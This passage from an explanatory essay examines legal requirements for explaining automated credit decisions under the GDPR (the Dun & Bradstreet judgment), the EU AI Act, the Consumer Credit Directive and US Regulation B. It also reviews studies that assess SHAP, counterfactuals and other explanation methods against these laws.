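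The full judgment, available from the legal database BAILII, shows how little the customer learned. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". This described the data's importance, but not whether any of it had counted against her. The information also suggested that her credit standing was very good, although the assessment had led to a refusal.

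An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was not enough. The authority responsible for enforcing the ruling decided that Dun & Bradstreet had already complied, so the customer went to court again. That court appointed an expert, who listed what the customer would need: the data about her, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. The expert also wanted Dun & Bradstreet to list scores from the surrounding twelve months, calculated by the same rule, so that the customer could check the information.

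The Court of Justice considered the wording of the right, its context and its purpose, which is mainly to let people give their point of view and contest the decision. It set the following requirements:

- The company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how.
- The explanation must be concise and easy to understand. Handing over a complex formula does not meet this requirement, and neither does a detailed description of every step.
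- The complexity of the model does not excuse the company from explaining it.
- If the company thinks that the explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the material to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. A national law can't exclude access to trade secrets as a general rule.

The Court also suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have led to a different result, but left this for the Austrian court to decide. The judgment does not mention importance scores. A list of scores could show which data the company used, but it may not show how different data would have changed the result, since the two-flag models have the same scores but respond differently to the same change. A counterfactual does show how the result would have changed.

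However, a counterfactual is more useful for recourse than for contesting a decision. An applicant who learns that an income of £45,000 would have been enough does not learn whether it was wrong to refuse them at £30,000. The separate right to see one's own data helps applicants contest a decision. If the file contains a mistake, such as the wrong time at address, a counterfactual can show that the correct figure would have been enough for approval.

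The Austrian court had also asked whether people must be able to verify that an explanation is true. The Court of Justice did not include such a test in its answer. It did say that Dun & Bradstreet would have to explain any difference between the actual assessment and the result the customer had been given. An applicant who receives a false but plausible explanation might never find a discrepancy to complain about.

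### The AI Act and the Consumer Credit Directive

The GDPR right concerns decisions made solely by automated means, while Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions in which a person uses an AI system's output. Article 86 requires organisations that use certain high-risk systems to give affected people "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, according to *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026). Annex III of the Act lists credit scoring among the high-risk uses. As with the GDPR right, one purpose is to let people contest the decision.

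An amending regulation, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed many of the duties for high-risk systems. It did so because technical standards and national authorities were not ready, according to the official text on EUR-Lex. For credit scoring, the postponed duties now begin on 2 December 2027.

On a literal reading, the right to an explanation in Article 86 already applies. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* states that the Act, as amended, applies from 2 August 2026 apart from listed exceptions, and Article 86 is not one of them. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk are postponed, so a lender could argue that until they apply, no credit-scoring system is high-risk for the purposes of Article 86.

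Under the EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which member states were due to apply from 20 November 2026, consumers can request human intervention if a lender uses automated processing of personal data to assess whether they can repay. This includes a clear explanation of the assessment and of the logic and risks of the automated processing, a chance to respond, and a review of the assessment and the decision. The directive does not generally cover mortgages.

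The right to a review lets consumers ask someone to look at their case again without first proving that the model was wrong. An explanation that only shows them which facts to bring to the review may therefore be enough, provided that the reviewer is willing and able to overrule the model.

### Reasons for refusal in the United States

Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the rule that implements it, Regulation B, have required US lenders to give refused applicants the specific principal reasons, whether a person or a model made the decision. The official commentary on Regulation B says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. A lender needn't explain how or why a factor counted against someone, so "length of residence" is an acceptable reason.

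The commentary also describes two acceptable ways to select reasons from a credit score, and they resemble importance scores with different baselines. A lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for people who barely passed. For the applicant in the first worked example, the comparison with all applicants gives −4 for income and −10 for time at address. Suppose the people who barely passed have an average income of £40,000 and an average of four years at their address. Comparing the applicant with them gives −4 for income and −2 for address, so income becomes the main reason. The lender would list both factors in this example, but if there were fifty factors and room for only four, the choice of baseline could decide which reasons the applicant sees.

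In circulars issued in 2022 and 2023, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, said that a lender can't use a model's complexity as an excuse for vague reasons, or choose the closest item on a sample form if it doesn't reflect the real reason. The 2022 circular also said that lenders who rely on post-hoc explanations must be able to validate them, which may not be possible for some models. The circulars only interpret the law. The duty to give specific reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B, and would remain if the agency withdrew the circulars.

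The legal basis for checking outcomes is less secure. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a lender can be liable for a policy that harms a protected group without sufficient justification, even if nobody intended to discriminate. This is a major reason US lenders look for fairer alternative models, as in the FinRegLab study. In April 2025 the president ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority, and in November 2025 the bureau proposed removing the doctrine from Regulation B. The proposal did not concern the Fair Housing Act, under which the Supreme Court recognised disparate-impact claims in 2015.

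Removing the doctrine would leave the notices in place but weaken the incentive to measure group differences. In the flag model, every refused applicant could learn from their notice that the flag was the reason, but not that the lender had refused 80% of one group and 20% of the other.

### What legal experts made of the explanations

*The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) asked legal experts to judge explanations of two loan refusals under the GDPR. A random forest made the lending decisions, and one of the refusals was a mistake. About thirty experts were contacted. Nine completed a questionnaire, and the researchers also held six interviews. Each expert saw a SHAP chart for the whole model and two of three explanations of the individual decisions, and answered as a legal adviser inside the bank.

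| Explanation | Experts who saw it | Clear to an average customer | Enough to contest the decision | Enough to check that it was lawful and fair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, whole model | 9 | No | No | No |
| SHAP, one decision | 8 | About evenly split | Evenly split | No |
| Counterfactuals | 6 | Mostly no | Yes, by a small majority | No |
| Rules, with a counterfactual rule | 4 | Evenly split | Half no, half unsure | Mixed |

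Counterfactuals did best on contestation, which fits the Court's suggestion, but a small majority among six people is very weak evidence. One expert thought counterfactuals would please customers by telling them how to improve their chances, but couldn't see how they would help assess the risk of discrimination. The verdict on lawfulness is to be expected if an explanation of one decision contains no information about how the model treats other people.

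The experts gave much the same answers for the correct refusal and the mistaken one. Several said that what matters is how the model works, not the result. State and colleagues concluded that they couldn't call any of the methods GDPR-compliant.

The study measured opinions, so it doesn't show whether customers could use any of these explanations to contest a decision successfully. It also assumed that the bank's explanations were truthful. The experts saw no conflict of interest between bank and customer in the questionnaire, but some did in the interviews, where one described "conflicts in many dimensions".

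### A ranking that puts SHAP first

Sovrano and colleagues took a different approach and judged SHAP more favourably. They rated ten methods from 1 to 5 on properties such as stability and brevity, decided which properties each part of the AI Act requires, and combined the ratings into a score between 0 and 1. For Article 86, SHAP came first with 0.80, followed by anchors with 0.68. The same formula gives 0.67 for DiCE, a counterfactual method, and 0.40 for LIME.

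SHAP's lead depends on its ratings for faithfulness. Sovrano and colleagues gave it 5 out of 5 both for including only features that influence the result and for including all of them. Yet in the college example, SHAP gave a score of zero to honours status, the only feature that determined the prediction, and nonzero scores to the other two. If SHAP's faithfulness ratings were 3 instead of 5, its total would fall to 0.67, just below the total for anchors.

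The ratings are the judgements of the researchers, who asked ChatGPT for first estimates and then revised every one after reviewing the literature. The ranking stayed the same when they slightly changed the weights of the legal requirements, but they did not test changes to the ratings. They state that a high score does not prove compliance. The formula also has no term for whether a person can use the explanation to contest a decision, although they name this as a purpose of Article 86.

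### The case for a short list of reasons

A longer explanation isn't necessarily better for an applicant, even though many of the objections to importance scores concern what they leave out. Biecek and Samek note that even linear models and decision trees become hard to analyse with as few as ten parameters. The gradient-boosting model in the FinRegLab study had 652 features. A printout of all its trees would disclose everything, but almost nobody could understand it, and the Court of Justice ruled out that kind of answer for this reason.

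A short list can also be enough when the problem is simple. In the Financial Conduct Authority's experiment, people were slightly better at finding a wrong entry when the message showed only the features that mattered. One of the legal experts said of the SHAP charts that customers "can contest the decision even if they do not understand the explanation", because they would know where to ask further questions.

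A lender could send the applicant the main reasons, a copy of the data it used, and the smallest realistic changes that would have led to approval, and give the full model and its test results to a supervisor or a court. For the applicant in the first example, the lender could write in two sentences that it had recorded an income of £30,000 and three years at the current address, and that either an income of £45,000 or six years at the address would have been enough. The applicant could then spot an error in either number. But they could not tell from the letter whether the lender is right to treat people who have moved recently as a higher risk. Checking that requires comparing predictions with repayments for many borrowers, and the applicant has no access to those records.
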